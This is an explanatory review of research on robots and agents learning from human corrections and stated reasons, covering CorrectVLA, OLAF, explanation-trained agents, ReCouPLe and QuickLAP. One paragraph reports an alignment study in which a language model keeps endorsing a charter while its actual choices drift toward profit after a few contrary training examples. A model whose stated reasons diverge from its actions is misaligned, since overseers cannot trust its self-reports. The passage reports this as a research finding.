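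Leaving the size of a correction entirely to a language model is risky. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to change the share of working time given to a task, with ten different words for the size of the change, from "slightly" to "drastically". When the prompt didn't give the current share, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a median of 50%, and "moderately" produced 45%. When it did, the current share usually mattered more than the word. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. The study tested one small model on office planning, so it doesn't predict how GPT-5 mini handles a robot arm. It does suggest a reason to keep CorrectVLA's fixed ranges, which at least stop "slightly" and "much" from producing the same push.

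### What the pushes repaired

The simulated results are for π0.5 alone. In those tests, the researchers reran failed attempts with the correction. On the physical robot, an xArm7, they applied the correction to every trial.

| Setting | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks the model had trained on | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
| Simulation, LIBERO-90 | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
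| Robot, pick-and-place, same object (two conditions) | 10/30 in each | 30/30 in each |
| Robot, pick-and-place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Robot, folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Robot, stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The 33 recoveries on LIBERO-90 came from corrections to just four instructions. The method did best where a task failed the same way each time. For example, it recovered 9 of 10 failures at putting a black bowl in the top drawer. It did worst on closing the top drawer, where each failure was different.

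Rerunning only the failures doesn't show whether a correction would harm attempts that would have succeeded. The researchers checked this for one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the microwave, by replaying the correction "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s" on all 50 episodes. It rescued 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes, so the number of successes fell from 41 to 38. Applying the correction only after a failure would have raised the number to 46.

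The researchers write the true gain as pρ − (1 − p)β, where p is the policy's failure rate, ρ is the share of failures that the correction rescues and β is the share of successes that it breaks. For the microwave this is 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41, or 0.10 − 0.16, a loss of six percentage points. Because the policy fails only 18% of the time, a correction that rescues 5/9 of the failures must leave nearly 88% of the successes intact to break even.

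A person who can reset the scene could still use the sentence only after a failure, and then the more favourable count is the relevant one. That count may include some luck, because VLAs such as π0.5 sample their actions at random, so the same starting scene can end differently each time. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this with a frozen π0.5 on four other simulated tasks. On a hammer task, 43.2% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 63.5% when a small trained network took over after the robot stalled. On the other three tasks, between 21% and 43% of failures succeeded on a plain rerun, and the network gave no detectable improvement. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* includes no plain-rerun comparison, so some of the 65 recoveries may be chance. Some of the 8 broken successes may be chance too, since reruns of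 the hammer task also lost 36.8% of the earlier successes.

But luck probably doesn't explain most of the result, because nine recoveries out of ten is far above the rerun rates that Sheng and colleagues found. The robot trials are stronger evidence because they count every attempt. π0.5 had succeeded in 95% of pick-and-place attempts before the researchers moved the robot's base. Afterwards, it did well only when the object was within the area its training covered. In the other runs of ten trials, it succeeded at most twice, and each failure was a missed grasp. One sentence per failing run, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write, brought the same-object runs to 10 out of 10.

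Moving the base shifted every grasp in much the same way, so conditions were close to ideal. The sentence worked like a recalibration. A fixed offset might have done as well, but the researchers did not try one. The two long tasks failed for another reason. The robot had scored 92.5% on folding a shirt before the move, but afterwards it completed at most one step.

### Who can judge the size of a miss

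The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos and asked it to write the same kind of correction. It recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts. They conclude that the person contributes a calibrated sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. The result also makes luck a less likely explanation for the success of the human corrections. If reruns often worked by chance, ten tries should have produced some successes, unless the model's corrections did harm.

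One small model with a simple prompt is weak evidence about what software can do. *FPC-VLA* (2025) describes a supervisor model trained to predict failures and write corrections with a direction and a size, and the complete system outperformed earlier VLAs in simulation. The system also smooths the robot's actions over time, so the corrections may not account for the whole gain.

Larger general models are improving quickly too. The researchers doubt that a stronger model would be enough by itself. They cite *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots directly. It had a higher average success rate than all 40 published robot policies on the benchmark, but it succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks, with errors in lift height, approach angle and the timing of corrections. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*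 (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on physical arms and found that the stronger ones noticed and compensated for sagging arms and misleading camera angles. The best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. Those models could look again after each movement, which is easier than choosing a push in advance from a video. Even so, the GPT-5 mini result seems unlikely to hold for long.

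The human side of the comparison is just as narrow. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves after watching the failures, and there was no user study. They knew what "more" would do to their robot, and they revised a correction if the next attempt still failed, although the first version was usually enough. The same annotator also labelled the failures and so decided which tasks would receive corrections. A new owner might see that the gripper was too high, but would probably not think to specify a window of 2.6 to 2.8 seconds.

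### A push without a reason

A CorrectVLA sentence such as "Down, more, 0.0–0.5 s" doesn't include the reason for the correction, so the correction isn't linked to the drawer's position. If someone moves the drawer or lowers the table, the software adds the same push at the same moment, and the person has to notice and write another sentence.

In the mug example, the correction "Up, more, 2 to 3 seconds" would produce the robot that merely copies a motion, although here a person described the motion instead of demonstrating it. The upward push is tied to a time rather than a place, so if the arm started further away, it might rise and come down again before it reached the laptop.

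CorrectVLA states that "nothing is learned" and describes the open problem as getting a policy to keep what a correction expresses and use it in other situations. QuickLAP extracts similar information from a sentence but uses it to change reward weights, which can affect behaviour in a new scene.

The closest thing to a reason in CorrectVLA is the annotator's diagnosis, made before the sentence, that the robot had the right target but the wrong amount. The policy never receives this diagnosis, but CorrectVLA suggests using it to decide whether a robot should ask for an amount, a target or a plan.

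### OLAF: relabelling the robot's mistakes

An earlier system did use verbal corrections for learning. OLAF, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, retrains the policy after a batch of corrections. Suppose the robot has to put tomato sauce in a basket and instead drifts to the right. The user presses a stop button and types "Stop. To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." OLAF then works through the following steps:

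1. It takes the last 15 time steps before the stop, about two seconds, on the assumption that the mistake happened then.
2. It gives GPT-4 the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects, and a menu of simple actions. Each action moves or rotates the gripper along one axis.
3. GPT-4 chooses the action that best fits the correction.
4. OLAF adds this action to what the robot did at each of the 15 steps, and stores the results as what the robot should have done.
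5. It retrains the policy on the relabelled attempts together with the original demonstrations.

OLAF has GPT-4 pick from a menu of movements because GPT-4 did worse in tests when it had to write the seven numbers itself. Every movement on the menu has the same size, so "slightly to the left" and "to the left" lead to the same relabelled action. OLAF therefore discards the degree words that CorrectVLA depends on.

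Liu and colleagues point out that "move to the left" is bad advice once the target is on the right. OLAF, like *Yell At Your Robot*, deals with this by pairing each correction with the camera images from that moment, whereas a CorrectVLA push is not linked to what the camera sees.

They tested OLAF on four simulated tasks. For each, they trained a policy on 50 demonstrations and then collected 100 more attempts with corrections. The table gives success rates in percent after retraining on those attempts.

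| Task | No relabelling | GPT-4 relabels without the person's words | Short correction | Detailed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing a can | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Threading | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Putting a square nut on a rod | 41.0 | 44.0 | 48.7 | 59.0 |
| Coffee machine | 16.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.0 |

Detailed corrections raised success by 17.8 points on average. GPT-4 raised it by about 9 points when given only the task and the positions, without the person's correction, so roughly half of the improvement did not depend on the person's words. A short correction, such as "Move closer to the cup", added only about 2 points to that. Naming the object helped little because GPT-4 already had the task and the object positions. The words that helped were directions, as in "Move toward to the left to grasp the cup."

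In one of the published prompts, the robot had to grasp the handle of the nut. GPT-4 misread the coordinates and wrote that the arm should also move slightly left, when the handle was to the right. It still chose the correct action from the menu because the person had given a direction, "you should move backwards to aim at the handle first". The correction also gave a purpose, aiming at the handle. GPT-4 could use the purpose to choose the action, but only the action went into the training data.

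Verbal corrections helped less when the person could also take over the controls. With both kinds of help, OLAF's success rate on the nut task was 76.3%, compared with 66.6% for a policy that imitated the whole recording, mistakes included. Sirius, an existing method that learns from takeovers and gives little weight to the moments just before them, reached 80.4% without verbal corrections. Adding OLAF to Sirius raised this to 82.1%, and the gains on the other three tasks were between zero and 1.6 points. On a physical arm, OLAF succeeded in 73.5% of attempts at one long task and 70.6% at another, compared with 35.3% and 52.9% for plain imitation. Liu and colleagues did not run Sirius or HG-DAgger on the physical arm, so part of OLAF's lead there may come from not training on the mistakes.

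A computer science student with no robotics experience typed the corrections in OLAF's test, which makes that test slightly closer to ordinary use than CorrectVLA's. But only one person gave corrections, and the system needed the exact positions of the objects and a handwritten prompt for each task.

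## Two controlled experiments on what an explanation adds

OLAF's corrections mixed directions, object names and occasional statements of purpose, so its results can't show what a stated reason adds by itself. Two controlled experiments come closer to showing this. One trained simulated agents on a task in which three features always indicated the same choice, and gave some agents sentences about only one of those features. The other had people teach each other which objects were valuable, through demonstrations or chat messages, while the researchers varied how much of the learner's view the teacher could see.

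### Three features that always agree

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent moves around a small room with four objects and has to pick the odd one out. In the basic version, one object is unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one. The other properties come in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects.

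The experiment on confounded features used different training rooms, in which the correct object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture at once, like a striped red triangle among three plain blue squares. An agent that went by colour earned the same reward as one that went by shape or texture. The test rooms separated the three features by giving one object a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The fourth had no unique feature.

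During training, a program wrote explanations based on what the agent was doing. When the agent stood next to an object, the program described it. After the agent made a choice, the program explained why it was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". In this experiment, each agent's explanations covered only one dimension, so an agent in the shape group got sentences about shapes but never about colours or textures.

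The agent learned to predict these sentences rather than read them. Its network has an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a memory, which combines those numbers over time. One output uses the memory to choose the next movement. Lampinen and colleagues added another output that predicts the explanation word by word. Training compares this prediction with the program's sentence and adjusts the network, including the encoder and the memory, to reduce the error. Predicting "triangle" requires the memory to hold the object's shape, which the output that chooses movements can then use as well.

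The agent needs no explanations at test time because it was trained to predict them and never received them as input. Supplying them as input instead gave no benefit. Combining the two was worse than prediction alone, presumably because the network could copy the explanation from input to output without learning anything about the objects.

Without explanations, the agents picked the object with the unique colour in 55.4% of test episodes, the unique shape in 24.2% and the unique texture in 15.4%. With explanations, they followed the named dimension 95.5% of the time when it was colour, 87.5% when it was shape and 86.2% when it was texture. Each figure averages three training runs. The difference was largest for texture, which the agents hardly used unless the explanations mentioned it.

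The reward fitted all three dimensions, so none was the true one, and the agents followed whichever one the researchers had chosen to mention. They would presumably have followed a mistaken reason just as closely. This matters outside the laboratory because people sometimes give the wrong reason, whereas the program always described the objects correctly. The agents also trained on the same kinds of sentence many times, while a person is likely to give a reason only once.

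### Why the sentences worked

The agents started with no knowledge of English, so "because" cannot have meant anything to them. They could learn what "triangle" referred to during training because triangles were red in one room and blue in the next, even though the right object was always unique in all three ways. A learner like this would struggle if the laptop and the hand always appeared together, because "laptop" would fit both. A robot that uses a pretrained language model has an advantage because it already has some grasp of what a laptop is.

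Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether any extra prediction task would have helped as much. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit. Explanations that were true of the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing led to slower learning on the basic task and no learning on the hardest one. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole image was also not enough by itself, even though an image supplies far more information than a sentence.

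Results on the basic task suggest that explanations helped agents use features they otherwise neglected. Agents with explanations solved the task 91.3% of the time in a flat, two-dimensional room and 92.7% in a three-dimensional one. Agents without them solved it 61.9% and 29.5% of the time, where a random choice among the four objects would give 25%. In the flat room, the agents without explanations had learned to use position and, partly, colour, but made almost no use of shape or texture. When the researchers made position and colour the only features that could matter, explanations did not speed up learning.

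In another experiment, the agent had to discover the relevant dimension, which changed from episode to episode. It had three practice trials with a "magic wand" that could change one object's colour, shape or texture, followed by a final trial worth ten times as much reward. In training, the explanation after each choice named the relevant dimension. When later tested without explanations, these agents succeeded in 96.9% of the easier episodes and 90.5% of the harder ones, compared with about 24% for agents trained without them. They had learned to change one property at a time and see whether the reward changed. Ngui and colleagues similarly held the robot's arm still and moved the laptop, but there the researchers chose what to vary.

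### Reasons for robots and language models

A stated reason has since separated confounded features for simulated robot arms too. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) learned a reward from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two recordings. Their robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour within each training task. When the task was to pick up a cube, that colour was red, so a reward that favoured red could fit every comparison.

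Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language encoder turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ and the task description into another list θ. A second network turns each recording τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length, and the reward is r = φ(τ)ᵀθ. The method splits φ(τ) into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φᵀψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

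The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥. Training makes r∥ account for the person's choice and, in the stricter of two variants, also pushes r⊥ to be equal for the two recordings.

As an invented example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), and suppose the recording with the large red cube has φ = (3, 2) and the one with the small blue cube has φ = (1, −2). The rewards are 5 and −1, so the model already ranks the pair correctly. But only 2 points of the 6-point difference come from the direction of the reason. The other 4 come from the remainder, which may include the effect of colour. The stricter variant adds a penalty proportional to (2 − (−2))² = 16, which shrinks as the second entries get closer. Once they are equal, the ranking depends only on the direction of the reason.

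Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. When the models trained on camera images from two tasks, ordinary preference learning ranked only 16.7% of the swapped picking pairs correctly, so it was mostly following colour. The stricter form of ReCouPLe ranked 70.7% correctly. With four training tasks, the figures were 53.3% and 96.0%. The larger cube was red in half the tasks and blue in the rest, so size and colour could be told apart in the full data. The shared sentence probably helped partly by connecting the tasks. The advantage was smaller when the models received the scene's state directly instead of images, and on one of the four tasks ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the ordinary method.

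Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. Accuracy on the picking task was then 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and 54.0% for a model trained on that task without reasons. But a program generated these reasons too, and Hwang and colleagues list the reliability of such reasons as an assumption.

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, used explanations typed by real people. Forty people recruited online compared videos of a simulated robot crossing a corridor among pedestrians, and half of them could also explain each preference. GPT-4 matched each explanation to a short list of features, such as speed and distance to people, and marked whether the person approved. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on preferences alone.

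Judged against a human labeller, GPT-4 identified the features correctly about 86% of the time, but 11.5% of the time it named one that the person had not mentioned. Most of its mistakes were about speed, perhaps because going faster helps the robot reach its goal and going slower makes people feel safer. People who had a preference explained it in 61% of cases, so a learner that depends on explanations will fairly often not get one.

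In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to choose ships for trading runs from examples that fitted two motives equally well, following a charter of rules or making the most profit. Earlier training on documents that described one of the motives determined which one the model learned. On new choices where the motives conflicted, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and models trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of the ambiguous examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%. The charter model still endorsed the charter when asked, so being able to state a reason is poor evidence that a model acts on it. The study involved no robots, but a few logged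 corrections that contradict a person's stated reason might do similar damage in robots.

The other warning is that added text can change a model's behavior even when it gives no reason. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, taught a small language model to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics questions. It then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its answers, it boxed 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes produced 62.5%, and the researchers do not know why. Other neutral sentences gave as little as 21.5%. A study that compares explanations only with no added text could therefore credit the reason with an effect that unrelated text can also have. Lampinen and colleagues guard against this by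 including irrelevant explanations.

### Show or tell

In all the studies with objects, the explanation named something the learner could perceive. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) examines what happens to teaching when the teacher doesn't know what the learner sees.

The learner steered a robot character around a screen for eight seconds, collecting objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The twenty objects were in four clusters, and the learner had time to visit only one. The learner could see the objects' colours and shapes but not their values. Circles added points, squares subtracted them, and triangles were worth nothing, while colour set the size of the gain or loss. The pair played ten rounds, with a teaching phase between rounds.

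All the teachers could see the values, but only half also saw the learner's colours and shapes. Within each group, some teachers could send chat messages of any length. The rest replayed the round while the learner watched. The final data covered 164 pairs, plus 111 people who played alone as a comparison. The table gives the mean final scores.

| Teaching method | Teacher saw values, colours and shapes | Teacher saw values only |
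|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values scored 59, and learners who chatted with a teacher who had the restricted view did no better on average. People who played alone and could see the values scored 168. Scores varied a lot within each group (standard deviations of 35 to 52), but the interaction between the method and the teacher's view was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Learners' ratings of their teachers' helpfulness followed the same pattern.

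### Why demonstration held up

Demonstrators only had to play well. Most went for the highest score, and those with the restricted view did this about as well as those with the full view. The learner watched the same movements on a screen that showed colours and shapes, and could notice that the demonstrator kept collecting circles even if the demonstrator didn't know that circles existed.

A teacher who writes has to choose words that the learner can apply. Teachers with the full view wrote rules such as "pink is high positive", which carry over to the next round. Teachers with the restricted view could refer only to places and past moves, as in "top left corner is the best", but a different cluster might be the best one in the next round. Words for position and order made up 19.2% of the restricted-view teachers' vocabulary, compared with 5.3% for teachers with the full view.

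The learners gained this robustness but lost some precision. When a demonstrator collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the combination made it valuable. The learners' later choices suggest that those taught by demonstration gave more weight to circles in general, while only those taught by chat with a shared view gave proper weight to pink circles, the most valuable kind. Chat teaching had a weakness too, because many teachers mentioned the best objects at once but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

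The same group, Sumers, Ho and colleagues, ran a larger follow-up, *Show or tell?* (2023). In the first of its two experiments, with 416 people, the researchers varied the complexity of the rule that separated good objects from bad. At the end they asked learners about every kind of object. Language taught the rule better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew with the rule's complexity. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. In the mug example, this would be like concluding "avoid the laptop" when the person meant "avoid the laptop if it is open".

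The second experiment, with 568 people, removed colour, shape and fill from some teachers' screens. This made teaching by language much less effective but had no such effect on demonstration. The restricted teachers could have listed the value of every object in every round, and one did, but it was slow and most did not try. When the rule was moderately complex, demonstration was easy for teachers and hard for learners, whichever features the teacher could see. With language, teachers and learners both found the task easy if they could see the same features and hard if they couldn't.

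### Shared perception and the puddle

Together, the experiments suggest that a reason helps most when it refers to something the learner already perceives. When features are confounded, naming one can show the learner which matters, as it did for Lampinen and colleagues' agents. Words can also help when the learner does not yet perceive the relevant feature, though those agents needed a great deal of repetition.

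The unobserved puddle is harder, and neither version of *Show or Tell?* quite matches it. In those games the teacher could not see the learner's features, whereas with the puddle the robot cannot see what the person sees. In both cases, the speaker and the listener lack a common name for the thing that matters, so there is good reason to expect words to be less dependable. The robot's images contain nothing to attach the word "water" to. When Park and colleagues told VLAs about an invisible barrier, the VLAs went over it anyway.

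Demonstration held up in the game because colour and shape, which the learner could see, fully determined the points, so a learner who watched long enough could find the rule. The robot could watch a hundred lifts over clear water and find no rule, because the water makes no difference to what its camera records. The game result therefore doesn't show that the robot should rely on demonstration instead.

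The restricted teachers' fallback, advice about locations, may be more useful here than it was in the game. If the person says "Stay off the left side of the table," both the person and the robot can locate that place. Such advice was nearly useless in the game because the layout changed each round, but a puddle tends to stay where it is for an hour or so. The person would have to say when the advice no longer applies.

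Sharing some perception may not be enough either. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), teachers revealed a few labels to students, who had to apply them to unlabelled items. Simulated students extended each label to whatever seemed most similar. Among teachers with the same error rate, students did better when their sense of similarity was closer to the teacher's, provided the teacher didn't make too many errors. So a robot could identify the right laptop and still wrongly apply "keep away from the laptop" to a closed one, or fail to apply it to a tablet. The method in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats what people choose to mention as evidence of what matters to them. It assumes that the system can match each description to the correct feature, which the paper acknowledges is difficult in practice.

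Sumers and colleagues ended the 2020 paper by proposing that teachers demonstrate the general behaviour and then give specific corrections in words. Someone who lifts the mug over the laptop and then says why is teaching in that order. *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (2023) tested the order with artificial teachers and learners. Demonstrations followed by instructions scored 34.3, against 31.2 for the reverse order. When the teacher chose its signals to be informative and the learner took this into account, the scores rose to 36.2 and 34.2, respectively.

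## A nudge and a sentence about the same mistake: QuickLAP

In that experiment the demonstration and the words came one after the other. People who supervise a robot often give both at once, for example by turning the wheel of a self-driving car while saying "Stay away from the cones!" *QuickLAP* (Quick Language-Action Preference learning) handles this case by using the movement and the sentence together to change the weights in a reward.

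### One push, two weights

QuickLAP extends a method that learns from pushes alone. Robots had traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, giving way while the person pushed and then returning to the planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push gives the robot information about how it should do its task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe an arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. If the robot learns from the push that lowers the mug, it will also carry the mug low over a second table, whereas if it only gives way, the person has to push it down again there.

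For each feature, the learner adds up the values along the path the robot had planned and along the path that resulted from the push, and d is the difference between the two totals. The learner assumes that people tend to make corrections that raise the score under their own weights, and that they avoid large corrections because pushing takes effort. These assumptions lead to a rule that changes each weight in proportion to d. With the step size in QuickLAP's experiments, the change equals d.

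Most of those experiments use a simulated car. Its reward has up to six features, which measure how close the car is to the desired speed, how well it keeps to the middle of its lane, whether it is on the road, and how far it is from cones, other cars and puddles. Each feature is 1 at best and falls towards 0 as the car does worse on it.

Suppose the car is near the left edge of its lane, about to pass close to a cone on that side, and the driver steers right. Moving away from the cone also moves the car towards the middle of the lane. If d is 1 for both the cone feature and the lane feature, the motion-only rule raises both weights by 1, although the driver may not care about being in the middle of the lane. If the cone had been in the middle, steering away from it would have lowered the lane feature, and the rule would have reduced the lane weight. In both cases the lane weight changes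 only because of where the cone happened to be.

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the feature that correlates most with each push. This suits a push that changes one feature much more than the others. It doesn't help with the cone, because the two features changed by the same amount, so there is no basis in the motion for choosing between them.

### Adding the sentence

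QuickLAP gets the missing information from the person's words. Its rule for the change in a feature's weight is

change = (v × d + μ) / (Λ × v + 1)

where the four quantities come from different places:

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| d | How much the push changed the feature | Computed from the two paths |
| Λ | How strongly the weight resists change | Low if a language model marks the feature as relevant to the sentence, high if not |
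| μ | The change in weight that the sentence calls for | A language model |
| v | How uncertain that reading of the sentence is | Computed from the language model's stated confidence |

Only d comes directly from the person's hands. For each correction, the system calls a language model, GPT-4o, twice, and both prompts include the sentence and the values of d. The first call returns a 0 or a 1 for every feature. Its prompt includes a warning that a feature can be irrelevant even if its value changed a lot, as with the lane. Masked IRL, a related method, also uses a language model to mask what doesn't matter. The second call returns μ and a confidence between 0 and 1 for every feature.

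The rule follows from a compromise between three demands. Writing c for the change in the weight, QuickLAP chooses the c that maximises

c × d − (Λ/2) × c² − (μ − c)² / (2v)

The first term favours a change in the direction of the push. The second keeps the weight near its present value, and the third keeps the change near μ, the change inferred from the words, more strongly when v is small. At the maximum the slope is zero, so d − Λc + (μ − c)/v = 0, and solving for c gives the rule above. If the words are so vague that v is very large, the change is close to d/Λ, the motion-only update. If the reading is almost certain, v is close to 0 and the change is close to μ.

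Here is the cone example with invented numbers. The driver either says "Stay away from cones" or "Be careful" while making the same turn.

| Sentence | Feature | d | Λ | v | μ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (motion only) | cone and lane | 1 | – | – | – | 1 for both |
| "Stay away from cones" | cone | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 / 1.099 ≈ 0.82 |
| "Stay away from cones" | lane | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 / 1,001 ≈ 0.01 |
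| "Be careful" | cone and lane | 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 / 10.9 ≈ 0.94 for both |

The first sentence separates the two features almost completely. The language model marks the lane as irrelevant, so the lane's weight has a high resistance and hardly moves, however far the car went sideways. "Be careful" applies equally well to both features, so the language model marks both as relevant and gives low confidence for how far either weight should move. The push then determines the update, and the confusion between cone and lane remains. In the study's settings, a v of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.8, and a v of 10 to a little over 0.25.

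In the actual settings, a feature marked 0 has a resistance of about a million, not the example's 100, so its weight is effectively frozen for that correction. If GPT-4o marks the wrong feature as relevant, a forceful push cannot make up for the error, and the driver has to correct the car again.

QuickLAP also caps μ at five times the size of d to stop the weights from jumping. If the push did not change a feature, d is 0, so the cap is 0 and the weight does not change. A driver who turns the wheel and adds "and go slower too", without touching the brake, would leave the speed weight unchanged. The method can thus use a sentence to interpret a push, but not to learn something that the push left out.

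The derivation treats the push and the sentence as separate pieces of evidence, but they are not fully independent, because GPT-4o works out μ from a prompt that contains d and the weights that result from a physical update. Some of the evidence from the push can therefore count twice, once through d and once through μ. *QuickLAP* explicitly assumes that the language model's readings are unbiased and its confidence meaningful, and suggests calibrating them in future work.

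### Where the improvement came from

In the driving simulations, a program played the driver. It had fixed true weights, with the weight on cones far higher than any other except the one on other cars, and it intervened up to four times per episode. It chose its steering by running the car's own planner with the true weights, so each push was the one an ideal driver would have made. Each push came with one of six phrases, ranging from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The researchers scaled the learned and true weights to the same overall size and took the squared difference, so the error measures how well the car learned the relative importance of the features, with 0 being a perfect match.

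| Scene | Motion only | Motion, only features marked relevant | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, two lanes | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle, two lanes | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error in every scene, and its error after one intervention was lower than either alternative's after four. The paper's summary reports a reduction of over 70%, which holds for the first two scenes. In the two busier scenes, the error is 23% and 35% lower than with motion alone, and the average error over all four scenes is 59% lower.

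The cone-and-puddle result is the most striking but also the least certain, at 0.076 ± 0.109. The paper labels the 0.109 a standard error, but the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their mean, so it is probably a standard deviation. That would mean the six phrases gave very uneven results in that scene.

The variant in the middle column uses the sentence only to decide which weights may move, then applies the ordinary push. This lowered the average error from 0.51 to 0.37, and adding μ and the confidence lowered it to 0.21. So perhaps half of the benefit came from the sentence picking out the right feature and half from the language model's estimate of how much the feature should count. On the simulated robot arm, which had to carry a block past an obstacle, picking out the feature barely lowered the error (0.102 for motion alone and 0.100 with the restriction), while the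 full method lowered it to 0.044.

It is surprising that the amounts came from GPT-4o and not from the push, since *QuickLAP* presents the push as the source of physical grounding and the sentence as the source of intent. "Steer clear of the cone" contains no amount, so GPT-4o guessed one from its general sense of how much such a remark should matter. Its guesses were good in these simulations.

The vaguest phrase, "Be careful," also did better than the worked example suggests. Its error averaged 0.277 over the scenes, compared with 0.167 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.514 for motion alone. In the example, the language model's output was uncertain about which feature the driver meant. GPT-4o apparently guessed, and the obvious guess for a car passing a traffic cone was correct. A driver who said "Be careful" because of a puddle would probably have been misunderstood, but the simulated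 driver never intervened for that reason.

### "Language only" is not only language

The researchers also tried a variant called Language Only, which leaves d out of the rule, so the change is μ / (Λ × v + 1). It did about as well as the full method in simulation, with errors of 0.202 and 0.206 in the four-lane scene and 0.043 and 0.044 on the arm. This doesn't show that the push is unnecessary, because the variant omits it only from the final arithmetic. GPT-4o still sees in its prompt how much each feature changed and can use those numbers to work out what the person meant.

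One of the six phrases used with the robot arm was "AHH!", which conveys only that something is wrong. The errors for the six phrases were so similar that even the worst must have been well below the error for motion alone. Since "AHH!" doesn't identify the obstacle, the language model must have inferred it from the change in the features and general knowledge of what usually alarms people.

In an appendix experiment, GPT-4o received the sentence but no information about the physical change or the current weights. The error rose sharply because the model could no longer tell which feature a vague remark such as "Careful!" referred to. This variant still doesn't test speech alone, since the simulated person also pushed. The researchers left out a version with no push, reasoning that people in this setting speak to explain their physical corrections. It therefore remains unclear how well QuickLAP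 would work for someone who only talks.

### Two studies with people

In the arm task, twelve expert users steered a simulated Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions, while describing their corrections aloud. Each had first seen the path the arm was supposed to take. Over three rounds of corrections, the full method and Language Only did about equally well, and both had lower errors than motion alone.

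A correction took effect roughly three to six seconds after the person began to speak. Recording the speech took about a second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two calls to GPT-4o took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. In the driving simulations, each intervention began at most 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so a driver would have made the next correction before the car had learned from the first. The researchers expect smaller models to bring the delay below a second.

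In the larger study, 15 non-experts drove the simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person used all three methods, each in a different scene. They watched the desired driving, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then watched what it had learned.

| Measure | Result for QuickLAP |
|---|---|
| Error in the learned weights | Lower than motion only (p = .040) and Language Only (p = .015) |
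| Overall preference | Ranked above motion only (p = .022) and Language Only (p = .048) |
| Understandable | Rated above motion only (p = .023) |
| Collaborative | Rated above motion only (p = .029) |
| Easy to use | No significant difference |
| Predictable | No significant difference |

With 15 participants and several p-values not far below .05, the individual results are only suggestive, though they all point the same way. The study found no difference in ease of use, but participants had to steer and speak under every method, even the one that ignored their words, so it could not show whether speaking is an extra burden. Participants were also correcting the car towards behaviour the researchers had shown them, which meant putting someone else's preference into words. People may be better or worse at explaining corrections based on their own preferences.

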